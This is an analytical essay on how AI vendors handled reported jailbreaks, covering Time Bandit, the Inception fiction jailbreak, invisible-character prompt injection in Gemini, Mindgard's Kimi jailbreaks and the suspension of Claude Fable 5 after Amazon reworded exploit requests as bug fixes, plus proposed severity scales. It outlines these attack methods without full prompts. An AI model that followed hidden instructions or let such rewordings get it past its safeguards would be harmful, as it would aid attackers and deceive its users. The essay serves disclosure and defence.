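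That supports the emphasis on universal jailbreaks, but the model treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, as the researchers acknowledge. An attacker could also retry failed questions or find the missing steps elsewhere, and an expert may need only one answer.

Testers earned the full bounty for answers with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, so they had no financial reason to look for better ones. People unwilling to sign an NDA did not take part. The prototype had a 44% refusal rate, so its null result can't be extended to the classifiers Anthropic later used.

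A null result from a well-run test shows that attacks have become harder. Familiar jailbreaks that work on unguarded models failed in the bounty, and most of the successful testers had to dilute their questions. The added difficulty helps against amateurs, but the result is weaker evidence of protection against experts with time and access. UK AISI reports that its team has found successful jailbreaks for every model it has tested.

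Outsiders have trouble judging claims about how secure models are. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AISI red-teamer says that social media makes breaking models look easy, while some company papers make it look hard. For example, *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one had already gotten the model to help with cyberattacks.

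## Reports that went unanswered, were disputed or were held back

People who joined a vendor's bounty programme knew where to send their findings, but those who reported vulnerabilities uninvited have had less success. Some vendors did not reply, and others said the behaviour was not a security flaw. Some disputed the finding itself, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when Shane Jones reported a way around DALL·E 3's safeguards. In a few cases the finder chose not to publish.

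Vendors often blur the difference between calling a reported behaviour harmless and denying that it happens as described. Other people can test whether the denial is correct. A vendor that calls the behaviour harmless usually concedes that it happens, so the argument is about how much it matters.

### Time Bandit

In November 2024, security researcher David Kuszmar found a jailbreak of ChatGPT-4o, later known as Time Bandit, that exploited the model's poor ability to determine the current year. He came across the weakness by chance while studying how the model makes decisions, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. SC Media reports that the security news site BleepingComputer later used the jailbreak to get detailed instructions and code for malware.

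According to Digitpatrox's republication of a BleepingComputer report, OpenAI referred Kuszmar to Bugcrowd, the company that runs its bug bounty, but he thought the material too sensitive to give to a third party. He also approached the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, without success. In December BleepingComputer wrote to OpenAI on his behalf and got no response. It then sent him to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's online platform for passing reports to vendors, and OpenAI answered.

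OpenAI was not completely silent, since it had offered Kuszmar a way to submit his report and he had declined it. But the programme it directed him to had excluded jailbreaks when it opened in 2023. If that exclusion still applied, Bugcrowd would probably have rejected his report.

CERT/CC notified OpenAI of a ChatGPT-4o jailbreak on 16 December 2024 and published its note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, on 30 January 2025, after its usual 45-day deadline. Its staff reproduced the jailbreak and found that one version worked without logging in. Unusually, CERT/CC treated the jailbreak as a vulnerability and gave it a number, VU#733789, as it would a flaw in ordinary software.

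Several times in a row, the staff also saw ChatGPT delete their prompt, tell them that it broke the usage policies, and then answer it anyway. A filter had evidently recognised the prompt but did not stop the model from answering. The prototype in Anthropic's private bounty had a similar fault. OpenAI could have fixed this part of the problem without any retraining, because connecting the filter to the model properly is ordinary engineering.

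It is not known whether it did so. The note records that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability" but not how or when, and elsewhere it still lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown". It is also unclear whether the centre ran its tests before or after the change. OpenAI's spokesperson thanked the finder and described the company's general commitment to safety, but did not mention a fix. The evidence for a fix is therefore one sentence from a coordinator that had been in contact with the company, and customers could not tell from it whether a reworded prompt still worked.

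### Inception, and what "resolved" meant

Kuszmar reported his next case, a jailbreak called Inception that relies on fiction, to the coordination centre early on. Another finder, Jacob Liddle, reported a different jailbreak. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by Inception, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Almost identical wording worked on all of them.

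A finder acting alone would have had to find a contact at each company. The centre notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, 50 days before it published on 25 April. It notified Meta on 18 March, 38 days before publication, and X on 8 April, 17 days before. There is no entry for Microsoft, although its Copilot is among the affected services.

The note reports that "various affected vendors" had made statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it reproduces only DeepSeek's statement. It records that the centre had received no statement from Anthropic or five other companies.

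The complaint of December 2026 arose from this case. *Anthropic* (2026), published on 5 December by the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, relays the account of a researcher it does not name. It links to an essay in *IEEE Spectrum*, which a summary by AInauten attributes to Kuszmar. The coordination centre credits him with Inception. In July he had described seven jailbreaks found with colleagues at the centre, two of which worked on Claude. He had told Anthropic about them, and the company had marked them "resolved".

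A few days before Anthropic's stock market flotation, he tried Inception again, and the same prompts still worked. He says the company did not answer his emails. It is not known whether Anthropic has replied since, or whether anyone independent has repeated his test. The coordination centre that handled the original report would be well placed to repeat it.

The complaint is therefore only that Anthropic did not answer the news that its fix had failed. It had dealt with the original report in some way. Failing to answer the follow-up may be a worse lapse than ignoring the original report would have been. By December 2026 Anthropic had known of Inception for about 21 months, counting from the centre's notice, so it could hardly plead lack of time.

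There are innocent ways for a "resolved" jailbreak to come back. Anthropic may have fixed the models of 2025 and then released others that had lost the protection, as happened with persuasive messages between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The company may also have tested too little. If a prompt still works with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − p)^n

If a prompt still works in 5% of attempts after a partial fix, someone who tests it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing only refusals, and could close the report in good faith. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 attempts.

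Software engineers run regression tests before each release to check that old bugs haven't returned. Model developers could do the same with reported jailbreaks, and it would take little work because the prompts already exist. Kuszmar argues that even a simple blocklist would have stopped his prompts, and he is right. A blocklist wouldn't fix the underlying vulnerability, but there is no good reason to let an exploit keep working word for word after its finder has reported it.

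According to the article, he also links the jailbreak to Claude agents that got into outside systems. There is no known evidence for this link, and an agent can go beyond its task without being jailbroken.

### Google and the invisible characters

In September 2025 Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, told Google that its Gemini assistant would read and obey text that people can't see. Some characters don't appear on screen, so an email or calendar invitation can look ordinary and still contain a message for the assistant. This method is called ASCII smuggling and is a form of indirect prompt injection.

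Google declined to fix a reported vulnerability in Gemini. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, the company replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix would not make users less prone to such attacks. Social engineering means deceiving a person instead of breaking a system, as a phishing email does. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* says that classing the attack as social engineering makes it the user's responsibility.

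Google's reasoning has some merit. If the hidden text only changes what Gemini tells the user, the user still has to believe it and act on it, as with the false claims people already receive in ordinary emails every day. Removing the hidden characters also wouldn't protect Gemini from instructions in visible text.

Writing as vict0ni in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, Markopoulos answers that Gemini reads people's email and calendars in Google Workspace, and that the attack targets their trust in it. An event might look like an ordinary meeting on screen while Gemini gives the user a different description. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* also describes hidden instructions in emails and invitations.

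I think Markopoulos has the stronger argument. The usual advice against phishing is to look closely at the message, which doesn't help when the text is invisible. The false information also reaches the victim through Google's own product. And the defence is easier than most in this field. A jailbreak filter has to judge what a sentence means, but here a program only has to delete a fixed set of characters. FireTail found that DeepSeek and Grok shared the flaw while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted it, so it is not unavoidable in language models. It is unknown what protected those three.

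The Gemini case is still weaker than EchoLeak, in which documents could leave a company without a click. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (8 October 2025) warns in its headline that the flaw could send sensitive information to a stranger, but for that to happen Gemini would have to act as well as read. If Gemini can send or share anything on hidden instructions without asking its user, Google's word "only" is wrong. Whether Google has since changed its position is unknown.

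Google's refusal did at least free the finder to speak, by the custom of its own Project Zero.

### Findings that vendors disputed

In its reply of 27 March 2025, DeepSeek disputed part of the Inception report and played down the rest. The report had apparently included what looked like DeepSeek's system prompt and internal parameters. The company said the model had hallucinated them and nothing had leaked. It accepted that the safeguards had failed, but called this a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability".

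Outsiders can't settle the first point, because only DeepSeek knows its real system prompt. They could ask for the prompt again in a fresh conversation, since a model that invents one is likely to invent a different one the next time. But a consistent answer would be weak evidence, because a model can also repeat the same invention.

DeepSeek may be right that its own design was not at fault, since a jailbreak that works on eight services with nearly the same words is hard to blame on the architecture of any one of them. The coordination centre partly agreed. It rated both jailbreaks as of "low severity on their own", but thought that their spread across so many services raised the risk. Its note lists DeepSeek's status for Inception as "Not Affected", presumably on the company's own account, but also includes DeepSeek among the affected services. Someone who read only the status would conclude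 that the jailbreak had failed there.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, gave a softer answer in 2026. Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, found that it could jailbreak two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Aliyeva reports in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later. Mindgard published its findings in September, 36 to 65 days after the first email. Mindgard may have sent the second email because the first went unanswered, but this is a guess.

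According to the Polish site Geekweek, Mindgard found that the jailbroken model would discuss anything, including biological weapons and assassination, and would suggest further harmful topics unprompted. Mindgard did not establish whether the weapons information would have worked, so it is unclear how much danger the flaw created. Mindgard reasonably argued that the safeguards should have prevented the conversation either way.

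After publication, Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the findings and talking to the researchers. It said outside testing was important to its models' safety, and that Kimi had generally refused a high proportion of such requests in internal tests.

Both companies can be right, because a refusal rate is an average over the requests the developer tried, and an attacker needs only one that the developer missed. The Brown University team showed this with GPT-4 by translating requests. Moonshot's figure would count against Mindgard's only if Moonshot published its tests, including the share that used jailbreaks.

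Mindgard also claimed that the jailbroken K2.6 could potentially run code on computing resources and connect to the internet, which might make it useful in a cyberattack. Aliyeva attributes this claim to Moonshot, but Geekweek attributes it to Mindgard, which is much more likely. Neither account makes clear whether the jailbreak gave the model access to machines or networks that were otherwise closed to it. Many assistants run code for their users inside a sandbox as a normal feature, but if the jailbreak did give the model such access, it also exposed an ordinary security flaw.

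Mindgard withheld the technical details needed to reproduce the attack, which limits the damage but means that outsiders have to take its results on trust. The company's business is finding such flaws, so it gains from publicity, as Microsoft did with Skeleton Key. An independent laboratory could check the results under a confidentiality agreement, but none is known to have done so.

### Whether the rules covered the flaw

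In the table, the last row compares each report with the vendor's stated reporting rules, so far as they are known.

| | Time Bandit | Inception | Hidden characters | Kimi jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | OpenAI | Anthropic, among others | Google | Moonshot |
| Found | By David Kuszmar, November 2024 | By David Kuszmar, by March 2025 | By Viktor Markopoulos of FireTail, by September 2025 | By Mindgard, July 2026 |
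| Reported | 16 December 2024, through CERT/CC | 6 March 2025, through CERT/CC | September 2025 | 27 July 2026, by email |
| Window | 45 days | 50 days | Unknown | 36 to 65 days |
| Response | Mitigated, method unknown | Marked "resolved" | Declined to fix | Internal review |
| Published | 30 January 2025 | 25 April 2025 | By 8 October 2025 | September 2026, without key details |
| What followed | Unknown | Finder reported in December 2026 that it worked again | No known change | Outcome of the review unknown |
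| Covered by the rules? | Not by the bug bounty | Yes, through a separate address | Not on Google's reading | Unknown |

A vendor's rules determine whether anyone will read a report, whether the company counts the flaw as a security bug, and whether it pays, but people tend to confuse these questions. OpenAI's 2023 exclusion of jailbreaks applied to its paid bounty. One practical argument for such an exclusion is that a bounty pays for separate bugs that engineers can fix one at a time, whereas a jailbreak can be reworded endlessly, so a company that paid for each version would pay for the same flaw many times.

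None of this justifies leaving the reports unread. Anthropic's arrangement is the clearer one on paper, because it has a separate address for jailbreaks and its bounty pays only for new universal ones. Kuszmar's finding of December 2026 was a jailbreak, so under Anthropic's rules it belonged at that address, but it was an old one, so the bounty would probably not have paid for it. A vendor that rewards only new findings gives finders little reason to check whether earlier fixes still work.

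OpenAI has since invited reports of universal jailbreaks through its biology bounties, but Time Bandit would qualify only if it got the model to answer the set questions. Someone in Kuszmar's position with a jailbreak on another subject might still need an intermediary. The coordination centre has shown that it will accept a jailbreak report and send it to several vendors at once. It can't make them reply, and its notes on jailbreaks list more vendors without a response than with one.

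Even a flaw that is plainly a security bug may go unfixed, so the unsettled status of jailbreaks can't explain every report that goes unresolved. *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw*, by Lyons, describes an ordinary software flaw. A browser extension that can control Claude Dispatch, a feature of Anthropic's products, can make the Claude Desktop application run code on the user's computer or on another machine signed in to the same account. Lyons reports that Anthropic had known about the flaw since May and had done nothing to fix it.

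### A jailbreak that its finder kept

On 24 July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publishing his methods soon after a new model appears, announced that he was withholding a universal jailbreak. His reasons appear to allude to the US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 the month before. If so, he was considering how the authorities might react to publication as well as how criminals might use the jailbreak.

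The claim is unverified but plausible, because skilled testers were finding such jailbreaks at the time. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, within six hours of starting to test the model. But a government institute's success with one model is not evidence that a particular person had a working method for another. It is also unknown whether he told any vendor and what, if anything, followed.

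A finder can back up such a claim without publishing the method, for example by posting a hash of the prompt. A hash is a scrambled version that can't practically be turned back into the original. If the finder later releases the prompt, anyone can hash it again and confirm that it existed on the earlier date. To show that the prompt works, the finder would also have to let the vendor or a body such as UK AISI test it privately.

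Someone who had already decided not to publish would give up only the option to change his mind if he accepted the secrecy terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties.

Withholding a method protects the public only until someone else finds it, and protects them best if the vendor knows about it, because the vendor can then block the prompt and look for related ones. If Pliny told nobody, the model he had in mind remained vulnerable to anyone who found the same method.

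## The jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The suspension that Pliny the Liberator seems to have had in mind began with a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone until 1 July. No earlier jailbreak report is known to have taken a commercial model off the market.

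Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Hardly anyone has disputed that it was narrow, but it is harder to establish what it gave attackers.

### Breadth and severity

A narrow jailbreak, unlike a universal one, unlocks only one specific behaviour that the safeguards should block. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's tests found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 and put the cost of finding one above $14,200, compared with about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures do not cover narrow jailbreaks like Amazon's.

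Severity is separate from breadth and measures what the bypass adds to what an attacker could already do with other models and tools. A technique that made a model write dozens of kinds of simple scam would be broad but add little, since many tools can write scams. One that only let an attacker use the model to find unknown flaws in banking software would be narrow but very serious.

Severity is hard to judge in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. Anthropic sorts such requests into four categories, which its classifiers for Fable 5 treat differently:

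| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's defences by attacking them, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
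| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches | Allow |

The classifiers block some low-risk requests as a safety margin, so someone who gets past them with such a request may obtain only an answer that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a minor jailbreak and puts every bypass of Fable 5 reported by then in that category.

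### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had the strongest safeguards the company had used. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company's own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

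Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get cyberattack-related information that Fable 5 should have withheld. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A Reuters source, in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, named Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week.

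The government may have approached Amazon first. Politico's source said officials had asked the company for its opinion of the new model. An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it stood to lose from a shutdown and had little commercial reason to exaggerate, though Jassy may not have expected the government to go as far as it did.

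Accounts of what happened next conflict. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Fortune, citing someone who knew Anthropic's side of the dispute, reported that officials abruptly set a 90-minute deadline for taking the model down, and that Anthropic had heard of no national security threat until then. Both accounts of the timing could be true if the 90 minutes were an ultimatum after a day of talks. But Politico reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued to officials that the bypass was narrow, which would mean he knew what worried them before the order came.

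Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The Commerce Department, headed by Howard Lutnick, had issued it as an export control, a rule that limits foreign access to sensitive technology. The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model. The letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

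On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

### Who had the report first

It is unknown whether Anthropic received Amazon's report before the government did. In its statement on the evening of the order, the company wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the directive, along with a demonstration of the technique, but it did not say when the report arrived or who sent it. It also described the government's evidence as only verbal, which suggests that the written report came from somewhere else, perhaps Amazon. In its 30 June account, Anthropic wrote that the government "became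 aware" of the report, but again did not say whether the company already had it.

The record of the case is therefore incomplete at the point that matters most for judging the disclosure:

- Found: by Amazon researchers, in Fable 5, by 11 June 2026.
- Reported: to senior US officials on 11 June. To Anthropic by the evening of 12 June, by an unknown route.
- Window: unknown, but three days at most unless Amazon had access to the model before its launch.
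- Response: Anthropic disabled both models on 12 June and had a new classifier by 30 June.
- Published: 12 June, when Anthropic described the technique in outline. No public copy of Amazon's report is known.
- What followed: a reporting programme, commitments to the government and two proposed scales of severity.

If Amazon sent its report to Anthropic on 9 or 10 June, Anthropic would have had a day or two to respond before officials heard of the flaw. If Amazon told the government first, Anthropic had no time to respond before officials knew. Answering a government's request for advice is not the same as bypassing the vendor, but Amazon could have answered the government and notified Anthropic on the same day. CERT/CC, which had handled the Inception jailbreak, could also have passed the report on.

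### How Anthropic blocked the technique

Anthropic's first statement describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* gives a similar account, in which Amazon reworded an exercise in attacking software as a request to repair it. Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

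The rewording works because a security flaw is a kind of bug. A model has to find the flaw before it can fix it, and a good test of the fix may show how to trigger the flaw. The request looks like ordinary maintenance to a classifier that checks nothing else.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise this behaviour. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It has not published how many attempts this figure is based on, or how well the classifier handles reworded versions of the technique.

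Even with a 99% block rate, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success if each attempt were independent. But Anthropic's monitoring should notice a user who triggers a classifier dozens of times, and a vague answer would be of little use to them. A 99% block rate is therefore a credible defence against this exploit, though the figure is Anthropic's own.

The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, as expected when the attack looks like debugging. Users had already complained that Fable 5 refused too much. Anthropic acknowledges the increase in false refusals but has not published its size, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the improvement in blocking.

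Researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so the fallback sends blocked requests to a model that may be able to fulfil them. This makes sense if the danger lies in what only Fable 5 can do, but it would do little to reduce any danger from the vulnerabilities that Amazon reported.

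### The case for withdrawing the model

The government has not published its reasoning, and the letter gave no details. The argument for withdrawal has to be inferred from the order and from press reports. It needs four premises:

1. The technique gets past Fable 5's safeguards.
2. It unlocks an ability that could do serious harm.
3. Attackers can't get that ability from other models or tools.
4. Withdrawing the model lowers the risk by enough to justify the disruption.

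Nobody disputes that the technique worked. Anthropic prefers to call it a borderline case, but it also trained a classifier to stop it.

The evidence of serious harm is mixed. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known, and the work as routine defence. But in the list of categories it published after the model's return, Anthropic classes writing exploits as high-risk dual use and states that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Code that demonstrates an exploit seems to fall into that category. The demonstration may have been too simple to use in an attack, as is often the case with minor flaws, but outsiders can't check this because neither the vulnerabilities nor the code is public.

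Anthropic's strongest reply is its comparison with other models. It reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In its first statement, Anthropic also said that other public models found the vulnerabilities without any bypass.

These tests are good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report. Several of the models belong to other companies, so anyone with the report could repeat the tests and easily expose a false claim. But the tests come from the company with the most to gain from them, and it has not published how many attempts each model needed or how much of a hint each one got. The hints matter because searching a whole codebase is much harder than examining a file already known to be faulty.

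The tests don't show whether the same wording could make Fable 5 search difficult code with the full ability of Mythos 5 and find flaws that the other models miss. Amazon's researchers may have tried the technique only on easy code, and a comparison on easy flaws would not reveal this. Anthropic writes that the technique "did not expose" any abilities unique to Mythos 5, but this describes only what happened in the report. Anthropic has not published a test of the technique on harder targets. Officials may have feared that it would work on them, but that is a guess.

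Withdrawal was also a blunt way to lower the risk. The order applied to foreigners, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. GPT-5.5 remained on sale, and no order can recall Kimi K2.7, which people can download. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it for defence, even though the bypass Amazon had reported was of Fable 5's safeguards. The government may have included Mythos 5 because the two share an underlying model.

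The argument for acting quickly is stronger. The vendor of a hosted model can withdraw it within hours and restore it as quickly, so officials who were unsure about the danger could stop it first and investigate afterwards. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China of using the same technique. If that were true, every day of delay would have mattered, but the basis for the suspicion is unclear. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had never raised it with the company, and that it blocks access from inside China. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched for earlier uses of the technique, though it is not known whether it did.

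On the public evidence, the weakest premise is that attackers could not get the ability elsewhere. Anthropic had compared the reported results with GPT-5.5's by the evening of the order, so a rough check took a day or two at most. The order would have been much easier to defend if CAISI had made the same comparison before the government acted, as it could have.

### Critics and defenders

Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation called the order "not well thought-out", pointing out that it even stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research. A Reuters story in The Straits Times groups him with experts who favour export controls on advanced models, which makes his criticism more significant. He objected to the order's reach and did not argue that the jailbreak was harmless.

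Techzine called the jailbreak minor at most and the American response outsized, while admitting that it knew little about the specifics. It also quoted a claim that Mythos had broken into classified systems for the National Security Agency within hours, which could have made officials nervous. Anthropic had promoted the Mythos models as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws, and a company that advertises such an ability should expect a government to worry when someone bypasses the safeguards on it.

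The order's defenders were mainly officials speaking to reporters, though outsiders have given them some indirect support. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee they will act. Officials had reason not to take Anthropic's word that the jailbreak was minor, which would justify asking for an independent test and perhaps a short suspension while someone ran it.

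Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry, because every safeguard in use is vulnerable to them. That warning applies only if the government recalled Fable 5 under such a rule, and nobody knows what rule it applied. The uncertainty may still have affected other companies. Techzine reported that OpenAI was holding back its GPT-5.6 models for a staggered release, and suggested that the Fable 5 case had frightened the company.

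### What Anthropic promised

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of the model, including narrow ones like Amazon's. The programme is unpaid and doesn't require an NDA. Unlike finders in the paid bounty, participants can publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company. Anthropic also promised that a team would monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

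Anthropic made four commitments to the US government. It will give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic engineers helping to test them. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research. And it will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

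The promise to share information would help most in another case like this one, because officials would hear of a serious jailbreak from the vendor, along with the vendor's evidence. But the government is not known to have made a matching promise to pass on reports that reach it first, as one may have in June.

### Two scales for severity

Software engineers rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the ten-point scale on which Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3. The industry had no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks, so Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe how severe this one was. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written for security practitioners, describes the attempt to create one as a sign that AI developers have reached a conclusion that people who manage software flaws reached years ago.

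In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times as serious as the one below. The rater scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn it. If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond existing tools, it is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, and the rater can choose a higher one.

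Because the rating compares a jailbreak with existing tools, it depends on when the jailbreak is rated. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

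The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Anthropic is a founding member, and the Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found the two proposals strikingly similar, though it could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's. The Forum's framework rates four components from 0 to 3 and combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest.

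Nobody is known to have published a rating of the Amazon jailbreak on the Forum's scale. The scores below are estimates based on Tom's Hardware's descriptions of the lowest and highest marks. The middle column shows the scores if Anthropic's tests on other models are accurate. The last column shows the scores if the technique would also have unlocked the full ability of Mythos 5 on harder code.

| Component | Other models can do the same | Technique unlocks Mythos 5's ability |
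|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 9 |

Scope gets 1 because the technique found several flaws, so it wasn't limited to a single target, but it worked on only one kind of task. A 3 requires at least two unrelated kinds. Deployment gets 2 because the request takes no special skill with language models, though the user still has to turn the answer into an attack. Discovery gets 3 because anyone can look up the idea in press reports. It would have scored lower before 12 June.

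The sum in the middle column is meaningless because a gain of zero caps the rating, however easy the technique is to find and use. The jailbreak would then belong with flaws that developers handle through ordinary policies, though the Forum stresses that this does not make them harmless. With a gain of 3, the same technique would score 9 out of 12 and no longer look minor. The scale reduces the June 2026 argument to one number, the gain. Officials and Anthropic would have disagreed about that number, but the scale would have shown them which test to run.

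The scale rates jailbreaks against existing tools, which, according to Tom's Hardware, include other language models with fewer safeguards. A capable model that is easy to jailbreak therefore lowers the rating of jailbreaks on every other model, even though the public is no safer. If all developers used the scale to decide what to fix first, the least careful company's weak safeguards would partly determine which jailbreaks the others prioritized.

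It also matters who does the rating, and Anthropic's draft doesn't assign the scoring to anyone outside the company. Techzine was wary of letting Anthropic write the rules for its industry, and both scales would probably give the lowest rating to the jailbreak that had cost Anthropic 19 days of sales. Amazon helped draft Anthropic's version, which is some reassurance because Amazon's researchers had found that jailbreak and thought it serious enough to report.

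According to Kumari, the Forum plans to test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. It advises against relying on the scale in the meantime.
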